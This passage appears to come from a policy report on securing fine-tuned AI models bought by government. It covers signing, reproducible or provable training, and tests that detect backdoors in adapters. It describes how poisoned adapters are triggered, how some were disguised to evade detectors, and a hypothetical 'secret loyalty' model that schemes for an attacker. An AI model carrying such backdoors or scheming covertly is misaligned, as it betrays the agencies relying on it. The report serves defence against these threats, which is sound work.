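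Some model files can also carry malicious code. Pickle, an old Python format for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and a malicious file can use them to run code on the computer that opens it. An attacker could then take over the machine without changing the weights. Weight-only formats such as Safetensors store numbers and their labels, with nothing to execute. NCSC-NZ recommends such formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant downsides.

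*DITTO* (2026) found that 929 of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3 per cent, still contained pickle files. Hugging Face had scanned most of the suspected files and labelled 21 unsafe and 2,998 "caution", which leaves customers with many files to judge. An agency can avoid this problem by refusing all pickle files, but the weights could still contain a backdoor, since a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers and loads from a safe format like any other weights.

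### How many models carry these records

The only broad count of signatures on published models comes from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which examined Hugging Face repositories with at least five saved changes. Developers signed 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes they saved in 2023, or about 0.06 per cent, and Hugging Face showed only 296 of those signatures as valid. The figures predate the OMS format and cover a different kind of signature, so they are a poor guide to 2026. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for adapters.

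In the same study, developers signed 97.1 per cent of files in 2023 at Maven Central, a registry of Java software that has required signatures since 2005. The share was 1 per cent at Docker Hub, where signing was optional but had its own built-in tool. The SolarWinds compromise of 2020 and the executive order that followed had no discernible effect on signing at the registries studied. This suggests that requiring signatures increases signing far more than a security scare or a convenient tool does, although the comparison is not an experiment and the registries differ in other ways. A requirement does not guarantee the quality of signatures, however. About a quarter of Maven Central's signatures in 2023 failed verification, mostly because of expired or missing keys.

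Some large suppliers have since started signing their models. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has put an OMS signature on every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. These signatures only help if customers check them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking at download still had to be done manually. Red Hat ships a tool that automates the check for some systems.

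Basic provenance information is more common than signing but still often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, of which 29.6 per cent had listings that named a base model and 7.1 per cent had listings that named a training dataset. Some of the models that list no base model are base models themselves. A contractor who starts from a public adapter will usually be unable to learn from its listing what data went into it.

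### What the law requires of suppliers

No general US rule in force appears to require a supplier to sign a model or provide a bill of materials for it. The two statutes that the Pentagon used against Anthropic let the government exclude a company but do not specify what records the remaining suppliers must keep.

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write rules that could fill this gap. The defence authorization law for fiscal 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) calls for a security framework covering insider threats, data poisoning and tampering. The framework applies to model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. The Pentagon must then amend its procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. Congress set no deadline for either step, but it required a progress update within 180 days, by mid-June 2026.

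Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the duties apply to contractors only once the framework exists. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it. A companion provision, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a security policy for the Pentagon's own AI systems on a similar timetable.

Enforcement may be slow too. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defence contractors show they meet security standards. In July 2026 the Pentagon halted the next phase of its compliance programme for contractors. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the decision partly to businesses' difficulty meeting existing standards.

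Outside defence, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed a contract clause for language models. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the clause's duties would extend down the supply chain to model developers, cloud operators and fine-tuning services. Contractors would have to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model or adding a supplier, and seven days' notice on finding that a change had weakened the model's safeguards. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that the clause was still a draft in July and that contractors were asking for further changes.

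The GSA draft has two weaknesses as a protection for integrity. A prime contractor could satisfy it by collecting written assurances from its suppliers, and nobody would have to disclose weights or source code. The draft also requires "eyes off" handling, which means contractors' staff cannot view government data. This protects confidentiality, but a company fine-tuning a model on that data might have to vouch for training examples that its engineers are not allowed to read.

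The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk for companies. This guidance could become binding indirectly, since Congress told the Pentagon to draw on NIST's security publications and GSA borrowed NIST's definitions of the roles in an AI supply chain. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors to the Pentagon, along with more voluntary guidance. Until such a rule takes effect, an agency that wants signed adapters has to require them in its own contracts and refuse to load unsigned ones.

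## The view that training should be repeatable or provable

A contractor can sign every file it delivers and still have trained the model on data it never declared. Some researchers would close this gap by having a second party do the training again. The contractor declares everything that went into the run, and the second party repeats it on its own machines:

weights = Train(base model, data, code, settings, random seeds)

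If repeating the training run with the declared inputs produces the same weights, those inputs do produce the delivered model. Suppose an engineer secretly added examples to the training run for the maintenance-report adapter, or edited the saved weights afterwards. The repeat run would lack the change, so the two files would have different hashes, and a reviewer could spot the difference without understanding the weights. Engineers call training that passes this test reproducible. Software developers already apply the same idea when they rebuild a program from its source code and compare the results.

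The comparison is only useful if two honest runs produce the same weights. With ordinary training software they usually don't.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In double precision, a format with about 16 significant digits:

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 0

In the upper line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1. In the lower line, the computer adds 1 to −10^16 first, cannot store the exact answer, and rounds back to −10^16, which loses the 1. The errors in real training are usually much smaller, but they build up because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

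Training normally runs on GPUs, chips that split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different GPU models divide this work differently, and that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions. The number of GPUs can also affect the results. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-weight model across four GPUs instead of two, and some of its predictions changed before any training had taken place.

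Random numbers cause further differences because training software uses them for tasks such as shuffling the examples. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, adds little overhead, but AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats it as a separate goal from making every bit match. The same seed may also give different random numbers on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each produce a different sequence from the same seed.

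Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how much honest training runs differ when repeated in *Proof-of-Learning*. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same order of data. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently, the repeat ended 0.955 away from the original. Software settings meant to remove randomness reduced this only to 0.569. But when they repeated one step at a time, each from the original run's saved weights, the difference was about 0.001.

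### Checking samples within a tolerance

Jia and colleagues therefore proposed checking short stretches of training. In their scheme, called proof-of-learning, the trainer regularly saves the weights as checkpoints and records which examples it used between them. A checker picks some of these intervals, retrains from one checkpoint to the next, and accepts the proof if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones.

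The scheme was designed mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to catch workers who returned bad results. Its security rests on the argument that faking a training record takes at least as much computing as honest training. That may deter someone trying to save money, but a foreign intelligence service would pay for the extra computing.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder test, in which the trainer may spend any feasible amount of computing on a false record. They used the fact that a language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just been trained on:

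memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this text

In GPT-2, with 124 million weights, this score tended to peak at the checkpoint just after the model had trained on the text. A checker can therefore test a sample of the declared data and see whether the trainer used it when claimed. With a 1 per cent sample, the new tests need about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

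This method is good at finding declared data that the trainer skipped. Undeclared data is harder to find because the checker doesn't know what text to test. Choi and colleagues could catch some additions by retraining suspicious intervals, but they acknowledge that small additions, including inserted backdoors, can escape detection, which is a serious gap for a government customer worried about tampering.

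In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared gradients, the directions in which each training step adjusts the weights. They first ran honest training on different GPUs to learn how much the gradients normally vary, then rejected anything outside that range. The method caught every deviation they tried on language, vision and image-generation models, and added 14.3 per cent to the computing on a Qwen3 language model. When they reused the limits under different conditions, it rejected honest work 0.055 per cent of the time on average and 1.1 per cent at worst. It is meant to catch only deviations that show up in the gradients.

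Any tolerance wide enough to accept unintended differences between training runs also leaves some room for deliberate ones. Published security analyses have questioned several earlier proof-of-learning schemes.

Sampling has a separate weakness, which exact comparison would not fix. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the chance that a random sample includes at least one altered step:

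P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Here N is the number of steps, k the number altered, s the number checked, and C(N, s) the number of ways to choose s steps from N. If a checker picks 10 steps out of 200, the chance of picking an altered one is 5 per cent when one step was altered and 41 per cent when ten were. The real odds are somewhat better, because replaying a step from the last checkpoint also checks the steps in between. Even so, sampling is a poor way to find a change to only a few steps.

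Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of finding faults by checking more of the steps that had unusual errors or unusually large changes to the weights. This cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests with altered learning rates. When the trainer had skipped updates, the audit took 38 per cent longer because the skipped steps didn't stand out. They also decided how many steps to check by using the locations of the faults, which a real auditor would not know.

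*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method in which the trainer produces a signed record with compact fingerprints of the weights and data at every step, and a checker occasionally replays a step. The checker can also use the record to ask whether the trainer used a particular piece of text. For a model with 2 billion weights, the largest tested, the method added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that signs the record, even though that program runs on the trainer's own machines.

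### Repeating the run exactly

If an auditor can repeat a training run exactly, the check needs no margin of error that a dishonest trainer could exploit. Researchers have found several ways to make training exactly repeatable. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate with extra digits, round after each operation, and record which way it rounded in close cases, so that the auditor could copy those decisions where needed. The resulting weights were identical on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

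Their method also finds where two runs first differ. Both parties save a hash of the weights at each checkpoint and compare the hashes by repeatedly halving the range, so about ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 checkpoints. A mismatch between final weights could come from sabotage or from one mistyped setting, and knowing the step where the runs diverged gives investigators somewhere to start.

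Donaghy and colleagues at the AI company Gensyn instead fixed the order of every sum on every type of chip. They also calculated each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. They used this method to train a language model, OPEN-1B, from scratch, and published its data, code and checkpoints. Anyone can replay a training step on their own computer and compare the result with the published record.

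Rhyner and colleagues avoided most of the rounding by training with 4-bit numbers, which are so short that the hardware can usually add up their products exactly. When a sum is exact, the order of addition doesn't change the result. Their software checks whether a result is guaranteed to be exact and, if it isn't, recalculates it by a slower method.

Xia and colleagues took a simpler approach and used the same type of GPU and the same software for both runs. They saved everything the next step depends on, including the weights, the random number generator's state and the position in the data. All 2,100 steps they replayed across three models matched exactly.

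| Work | Model and training | Hardware on which results matched | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million weights, fine-tuned | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40% more time for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Donaghy and colleagues | OPEN-1B, 1.6 billion weights, trained from scratch | Processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs | About five times the cost of ordinary training |
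| Rhyner and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion weights, 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 11.8–60.5% more time per step at larger input sizes |
| Xia and colleagues | Up to 14 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA | Same type of GPU and same software | 13.4–49.9% more time at 7 billion weights |

The overheads are not directly comparable, since the models and baselines differ. Still, matching results across very different chips added by far the most overhead, and government customers may not need it, because they can specify the GPU type and software versions in the contract and keep a similar machine for audits.

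Some suppliers may already have much of the necessary software, because repeatable runs make faults easier to find. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, whose collaboration includes ByteDance, compare runs bit by bit to debug large-scale training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) credits DeepSeek-V4 with making a frontier training system deterministic from end to end. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, although deterministic training can slow attention, one of a language model's main calculations, by up to 37.9 per cent. The paper's scheduling method recovers part of the lost speed.

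Repeating reinforcement learning is harder because the model generates its own examples during training. Choi and colleagues' data-checking method doesn't cover this kind of training. But *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have since made a full reinforcement learning run repeatable, and it treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem that takes extra resources.

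### What repeating a fine-tune would cost

If the maintenance-report adapter was trained with three passes through 10,000 examples, at 32 examples per step, the training took about 938 steps. Xia and colleagues, who used the same batch size in their main experiments, measured 3.47 seconds per step for a model with 7 billion weights and 5.48 seconds for one with 14 billion, on a single GPU with repeatable settings. At those speeds, repeating the training would take about 54 minutes for the smaller model and 86 minutes for the larger one.

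The examples were at most 512 tokens long, or a few hundred words, so long maintenance reports would take more time. A larger base model would also take longer. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 70-billion-weight model would need about nine GPU-hours, spread over several of these GPUs because it would not fit on one.

By comparison, training OPEN-1B used 48 GPUs for 29.5 days, or about 34,000 GPU-hours, for a model less than a quarter the size of the 7-billion-parameter model. This is why schemes for checking a whole base model rely on sampling or on many volunteers. An agency checking an adapter can repeat every step, so it doesn't have to accept only a 5 per cent chance of finding a single altered step.

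Staff and equipment would probably cost more than the computing. The agency needs people who can run the training, a compatible machine, and a saved copy of every software package the contractor used. It also has to repeat the check each time the contractor retrains the adapter.

### Evidence from secure hardware

If nobody else can repeat the run, the trainer can offer evidence from the machine that did it. Some processors and GPUs can isolate a program so that even the machine's administrators cannot read or alter it. When the program starts, the hardware produces an attestation, which is a measurement of the software signed with a key that can be traced to the chip maker.

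On NVIDIA's recent Blackwell GPUs, the customer checks two reports about the software, one from the main processor and one from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU releases the keys for the protected session only after its attestation passes. *PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation from the software to the work it does. It uses Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs to produce evidence that ties an operation, such as training, to particular inputs and outputs.

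Attestation is most useful against the cloud operator's administrators, who could otherwise change a file while the job was running. It doesn't show that the approved program is free of flaws or that its training data is sound. It also adds the chip maker to the suppliers the customer has to trust. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails completely if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

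Older computers often have this protection only in the main processor, which is too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which the protected processor keeps the model and spot-checks calculations done on an ordinary GPU. Training across several machines adds another difficulty. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how models are made, leaves attestation between machines for future work. A small adapter avoids this problem if it can be trained on one machine.

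### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a contractor show that it followed the declared procedure without revealing the data or the weights. The contractor first publishes commitments, values that bind it to specific data and weights without disclosing them. It then expresses the training calculations as equations and proves that the committed values satisfy them. The checker tests the equations at randomly chosen points, and a false result has a negligible chance of passing.

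These proofs used to be far too slow for language models. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has since applied proofs to LoRA fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion weights, covering the calculation of each answer, the gradients and the changes to the adapter.

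*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each LoRA step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. At that speed, proving the 938 steps in the example above would take between four and eight hours, or longer if each step handled more text than in the published test. The contractor could run this overnight. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a customer can check it in under 200 milliseconds. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes proofs of training as prototypes.

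For now, repeating the training run is quicker and simpler than producing a proof, if a trusted second party can have the data. A proof is more attractive when the data is secret, because the checker needs neither a clearance nor a GPU. The checker could confirm that the contractor followed the procedure but could not judge whether the training examples were good.

### Secret data and corrupted inputs

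Repeating a classified fine-tune requires the training data, the base model's weights and a suitable machine on the closed network. Most company staff would not see the data under the Pentagon's reported plan, and suppliers of closed models generally don't give customers the weights, so neither side could repeat the run alone. Choi and colleagues suggest checking secret material on a disconnected cluster that both parties trust, and an accredited government data centre could host that cluster.

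The people who repeat the training also have to be independent. If the same administrators control both runs, one of them can make the same change twice. Srivastava and colleagues imagine competing training companies auditing each other, but their method only works if the supplier is willing to show its weights to the auditor. A separate cleared team within government may be more realistic, if it has its own accounts and machines and gets its copy of the data before the contractor starts training.

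Even an independent team will reproduce any problem in the declared inputs. If someone poisoned the dataset before the contractor declared it, both runs will learn from the poisoned examples and the hashes will match. Xia and colleagues state that their audit cannot detect this case. A compromised software package could also affect both runs in the same way if both teams install it. Obtaining the software independently would help, but the training becomes harder to repeat exactly as the two systems differ more.

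Repeatable training still makes poisoning riskier for the attacker. An insider can no longer add examples during the run and delete them afterwards, because the final model would not match the declared data. The examples have to stay in a file that other people keep and can search years later, though reviewers would still have to recognise them as bad. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar point about bias, which their audit cannot remove but can help trace to the declared data.

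A repeat run also takes the base model as given. Jia and colleagues propose a chain of trust, in which the proof for a fine-tuned model depends on an earlier proof for the model it started from. OPEN-1B has a public training record that could support such a chain. With a closed commercial model, the chain normally stops at the weights the supplier provides, so repeating the fine-tuning would reproduce any backdoor already in them.

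## The view that the finished model should be examined

Any backdoor in a model is in the weights the customer receives, regardless of how it got there. A good enough test of those weights could find a backdoor that came from declared data or from the base model, whereas repeating the training run would only reproduce it. The weights can also be tested when the records are gone. *ToxScreen* (2026), which presents a collection of backdoored models for testing detectors, points out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data before an auditor arrives.

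Ordinary acceptance tests are a poor way to look, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical detector must therefore assume nothing about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. In practice every method assumes something:

| Method | What the tester needs | What it assumes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
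| Behavioural probing | Permission to query the model | Some test inputs resemble the trigger | A score, and the inputs that changed the answers |
| Trigger recovery, as in Microsoft's scanner | The model's weights | The model has memorised its poisoned examples | Candidate triggers that the tester can try |
| Statistics on adapter weights | The separate adapter file, plus adapters known to be clean and sometimes poisoned ones | Poisoning changes the correction in a regular way | A score for the whole adapter |
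| Classifiers on activations | Access to the model's internal calculations as it runs | Triggered inputs cause unusual internal values | An alarm about one input |
| Comparison with the base model | Both models, usually with their weights | The base model is sound | Words or patterns that fine-tuning changed |

A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models, or triggered inputs, that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean ones it flags. Many studies also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

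### Probing behaviour

The simplest test is to add phrases to ordinary inputs and see whether any of them changes the answers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) applied this test to adapters that classify text as harmless or as an attempt to hijack an AI system. Its detector put each of 21 phrases in front of hostile inputs and recorded how often the adapter then called them harmless. One score was the average over all the phrases, and the other measured how far the most effective phrase stood out.

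Lelle made all 34 adapters (4 clean, 30 poisoned) for the same task and the same Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Both scores had an AUC of 1 as long as the list contained phrases similar to the trigger, even if the trigger itself was missing. Without any similar phrases, the AUC fell to about 0.92, and the two scores caught 25 and 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters with no false positives. The lack of false positives means little, because Lelle based the threshold on the highest score among the four clean adapters and tested no other clean ones.

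The thresholds did give the right verdict on adapters for other base models, seven for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and four for a Llama model with 1 billion, though each group had only one clean adapter. But the Llama model had learned to respond to a different part of the same trigger, so a list of phrases that suits one base model may be wrong for another. When Lelle switched to a different trigger and left all similar phrases off the list, the score for the most effective phrase failed entirely.

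### Recovering the trigger

A tester who cannot guess the trigger might be able to extract it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. The team found that backdoored models memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, lets it generate text under 510 settings, and collects the fragments that keep recurring.

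It then puts each fragment in front of a few plain questions and calculates a score, which in simplified form is:

score = a × attention + b × randomness + c × likelihood of the normal answer

Attention here means how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the question. A working trigger tends to lower all three terms because the model handles it almost separately from the question, the output becomes more predictable, and the usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough. A fragment doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, since partial versions often set off the backdoor too.

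Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose hidden behaviour was a fixed reply (88 per cent) and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, that result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 20 per cent.

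On the 12 Llama models with fixed replies, the scanner found 83 per cent. BAIT, an earlier detector that searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger, found 77 per cent.

The team tested the scanner on models made with the same recipes as those in which they had first noticed the warning signs. The last step also needs a way to measure a change in behaviour, and the team used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Someone would have to devise a third to detect a backdoor that subtly altered orders for spare parts. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

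### Statistics on adapter weights

A tester who has the adapter file can multiply B by A and study the correction without running the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked at its singular values, which measure how strongly the correction acts in each of its independent directions. They expected a backdoor to concentrate the correction in a few directions, because a rule linking one trigger to one response is simple. One of their measures is the largest value's share of the total:

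E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Singular values of 6, 1 and 1 give E = 0.75, while 3, 3 and 2 give 0.375. The team calculated E and four other statistics for each of four tables in one layer of the model, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers.

They did this for three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, calibrating the classifier for each on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and testing it on 50 new ones of each kind. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly. But the test adapters were made in much the same way as the calibration adapters. The poisoned ones used the same two types of trigger, and the clean ones were trained on four of the same eight datasets. The result therefore shows that the classifier detects new examples of the kinds of backdoor it was calibrated on. The method also assumes that the attacker isn't trying to evade it, and each new base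 model needs its own calibration set, including poisoned adapters.

Lelle used a single statistic. For a table with d rows and k columns, it starts from the typical size of the numbers in the correction:

size = ‖BA‖ / √(d × k)

where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The statistic is the standard deviation of this size across the 196 tables that each adapter corrects. On the 34 adapters for the smaller Qwen model its AUC was 1, and it caught all six poisoned adapters that one or both behavioural scores had missed. The margin was narrow, though. The lowest poisoned value was only about 1 per cent above the highest clean one.

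The test failed on a model with 7 billion weights. Its AUC across 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters was about 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than poisoning did. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried detected 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. On the small Llama model, other statistics separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, while the original statistic did little better than guessing. Even on the original model, a threshold set for adapters of rank 16 detected no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

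The results of these two studies also differ on what a poisoned adapter looks like. Lelle found measures of concentration in a few directions close to useless, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that E alone averaged between 0.75 and 0.83 on their three models. The most likely explanation is that the mark a backdoor leaves depends on the model and how it was trained. If so, no single statistic will make a good general test.

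### Monitoring the model as it runs

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing an input. In Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, simple classifiers on these numbers had AUCs above 0.99 on the company's own backdoored models. The researchers derived the classifiers from generic pairs, such as "yes" and "no" in reply to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they needed no examples containing the trigger. Similar classifiers did less well on a backdoored model from another research group. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that these classifiers could separate harmful requests from harmless ones but could not fully separate inputs with the trigger from those without it.

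Monitoring offers a way to use an adapter that nobody has managed to clear. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, a project from Michigan Technological University and two other American universities, reject suspicious prompts and leave the adapter unchanged. An adapter multiplies incoming numbers by A before it multiplies them by B, and the detector measures the output of A for each fragment of the prompt. At each place where the adapter attaches to the model, it calculates:

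s = M × ln(1 + M / m)

M is the largest output and m is the average. If m is 1, raising M from 2 to 8 raises the score s from 2.2 to 17.6, so a sharp spike at one point in the prompt produces a high score. The detector first runs 40 ordinary prompts to find the 5 per cent of places where s is steadiest. It then rejects any prompt whose average score at those places is far above normal.

Obidov and colleagues tested the method on 75 backdoored adapters from a public benchmark, which cover five base models, five kinds of attack and three hidden behaviours. It rejected 98.49 per cent of 12,475 triggered prompts and let through 96.59 per cent of the same number of clean ones. Calibration used only general-purpose prompts, so the detector had no examples of the benchmark's triggers. The detector added about 30 milliseconds per prompt. ONION, an older method that uses only the prompt's text, rejected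 72 per cent of the triggered prompts.

The false alarms would be a nuisance in daily use. The threshold rejected 34 in 1,000 clean prompts, compared with about 1 in 1,000 if clean scores had followed a normal distribution. An office sending 10,000 legitimate prompts a day would have about 340 rejected, possibly more if its prompts differ from the calibration prompts. Because every adapter in the test was backdoored, the results don't show how often the detector would reject legitimate prompts to a clean adapter, which is what most agencies will have.

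### Comparing the fine-tune with its base

A tester with both sets of weights can isolate what fine-tuning changed, even if someone has merged the adapter into the model:

ΔW = W' − W

Zhong and Raghunathan take the strongest directions in ΔW and measure how closely the activations line up with each one during ordinary use. Their method flags an input when any of these measurements falls outside the range seen so far. They tested nine kinds of backdoored model, most of them made by other researchers, and set the normal ranges using public chatbot conversations that contained no triggers. The method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered inputs, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent.

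Their bound on false alarms follows from the chance that an ordinary input sets a record. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value yet in a particular direction and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. A detector that monitors t directions therefore has a false positive rate of at most about 2t/n. They used 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers, so the bound drops to 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower, since one odd input may set several records at once.

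Comparison can also help before a model goes into service. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses the output probabilities of the two models to find words that fine-tuning made more likely. For the maintenance-report adapter, an auditor would expect the list to contain the names of parts and faults, and should investigate if one supplier's name came top.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models. They made five backdoors for one base model with 4 billion weights and tested them in 12 variations, half of which they had disguised by training them to behave like the base model on clean inputs. The best method translates the strongest directions in ΔW, the change in weights from fine-tuning, into words. In 11 of the 12 variations, its first ten words included one that named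 the hidden behaviour. Methods based on outputs and activations did badly on the disguised models. The weight-based methods failed against other disguises, and no method worked against all of them.

The team knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to spot it in a list. The team also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so the methods had found traces of ordinary fine-tuning. Earlier studies of these comparison methods apparently did not use such controls, and some of their successes may have the same explanation.

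Comparing the two models' answers takes fewer resources, but it only finds behaviour that the test prompts bring out. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used a language model to describe the differences. This detected that one fine-tuned model gave harmful advice, but missed another model's hidden assumption that the user was a woman, which rarely showed in answers to the 1,000 prompts used. A method can also find clues to a backdoor without confirming it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), phrases resembling the trigger ranked highest for one backdoored model, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour.

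### What a government customer can demand

A government can require in its contract the access that these tests need. This includes the adapter as a separate file, the exact base model, and white-box access, meaning the right to run the base and fine-tuned models on its own machines and read their weights and activations. It could then use every method described here. *ToxScreen* makes the general point that whether a backdoor can be detected depends on the defender's access.

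An agency can also make better controls than most researchers have had. It could check the answers in a sample of its own records and have a separate team train clean adapters on that sample. If each adapter takes about an hour, as estimated for repeating the maintenance adapter's training, 20 would take less than a day on one GPU. They would give the agency a realistic picture of normal variation, although Lelle concluded that more clean adapters would not have made the weight statistic work on the larger Qwen model.

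An agency can also tolerate a higher false positive rate than a public site can. A public site that screened 100,000 clean adapters at a rate of 1 per cent would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. An agency that receives 20 adapters a year could accept a rate of 5 per cent, because it would have only about one false alarm a year and could have the contractor explain the result or repeat the training.

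If the supplier of a closed commercial model doesn't let cleared government testers work with the weights, the tests have to be run by the supplier or the cloud operator, whose employees are among the people who could have tampered with the model. Even with full access, comparing the fine-tuned model with its base would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the base. Microsoft's scanner needs no base model for comparison, so it could in principle look for such a backdoor, but the largest model in its published tests had 14 billion weights.

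## The view that people with access matter most

Somebody has to sign the files, repeat the training and run the tests, and a dishonest person in any of those jobs can defeat the safeguard. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that inside access matters most during fine-tuning.

Base models learn from huge amounts of public text, so an outsider can publish bad material and hope that a developer collects it, but cannot control whether it survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, mostly uses private data, so corrupting it usually takes inside access. An insider can also find out what the filters detect. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly, because they expect attacks to come through the public internet and may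 underestimate the risk from their own staff.

The claim about private data is nearly a matter of fact, and the report acknowledges exceptions, such as user ratings that companies feed back into training. The claim about weaker vetting is a judgement that isn't supported by measurements. There is better evidence that filters can fail once bad data gets in. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI model could not filter out poisoned examples even after researchers had explained the attack to it.

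The report covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, so applying it to a small fine-tuned government model goes beyond its scope. Most of it still applies, but "private" data can have many authors, as the maintenance reports do, and an agency that trains on letters from the public lets outsiders write part of its dataset.

### Who might do it, and why

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A sabotaged maintenance model would draft consistently poor orders, which ordinary performance tests would probably reveal. They describe three kinds of subversion. Political bias is the easiest to find because it appears whenever the subject comes up. Backdoors can stay dormant during testing. A model with a "secret loyalty", the third kind, would scheme for the attacker without needing a trigger.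 Banerjee and Aarne call this the gravest long-term danger but judge that models could not yet do it.

| Threat actor | The report's judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | Most likely to attack | Past sabotage of nuclear and industrial systems, plus reasoning about motive |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Reasoning about access, knowledge and fear of prosecution |
| Terrorist organisations | Moderately likely to try, less likely than governments to succeed | Reasoning about money and skill |
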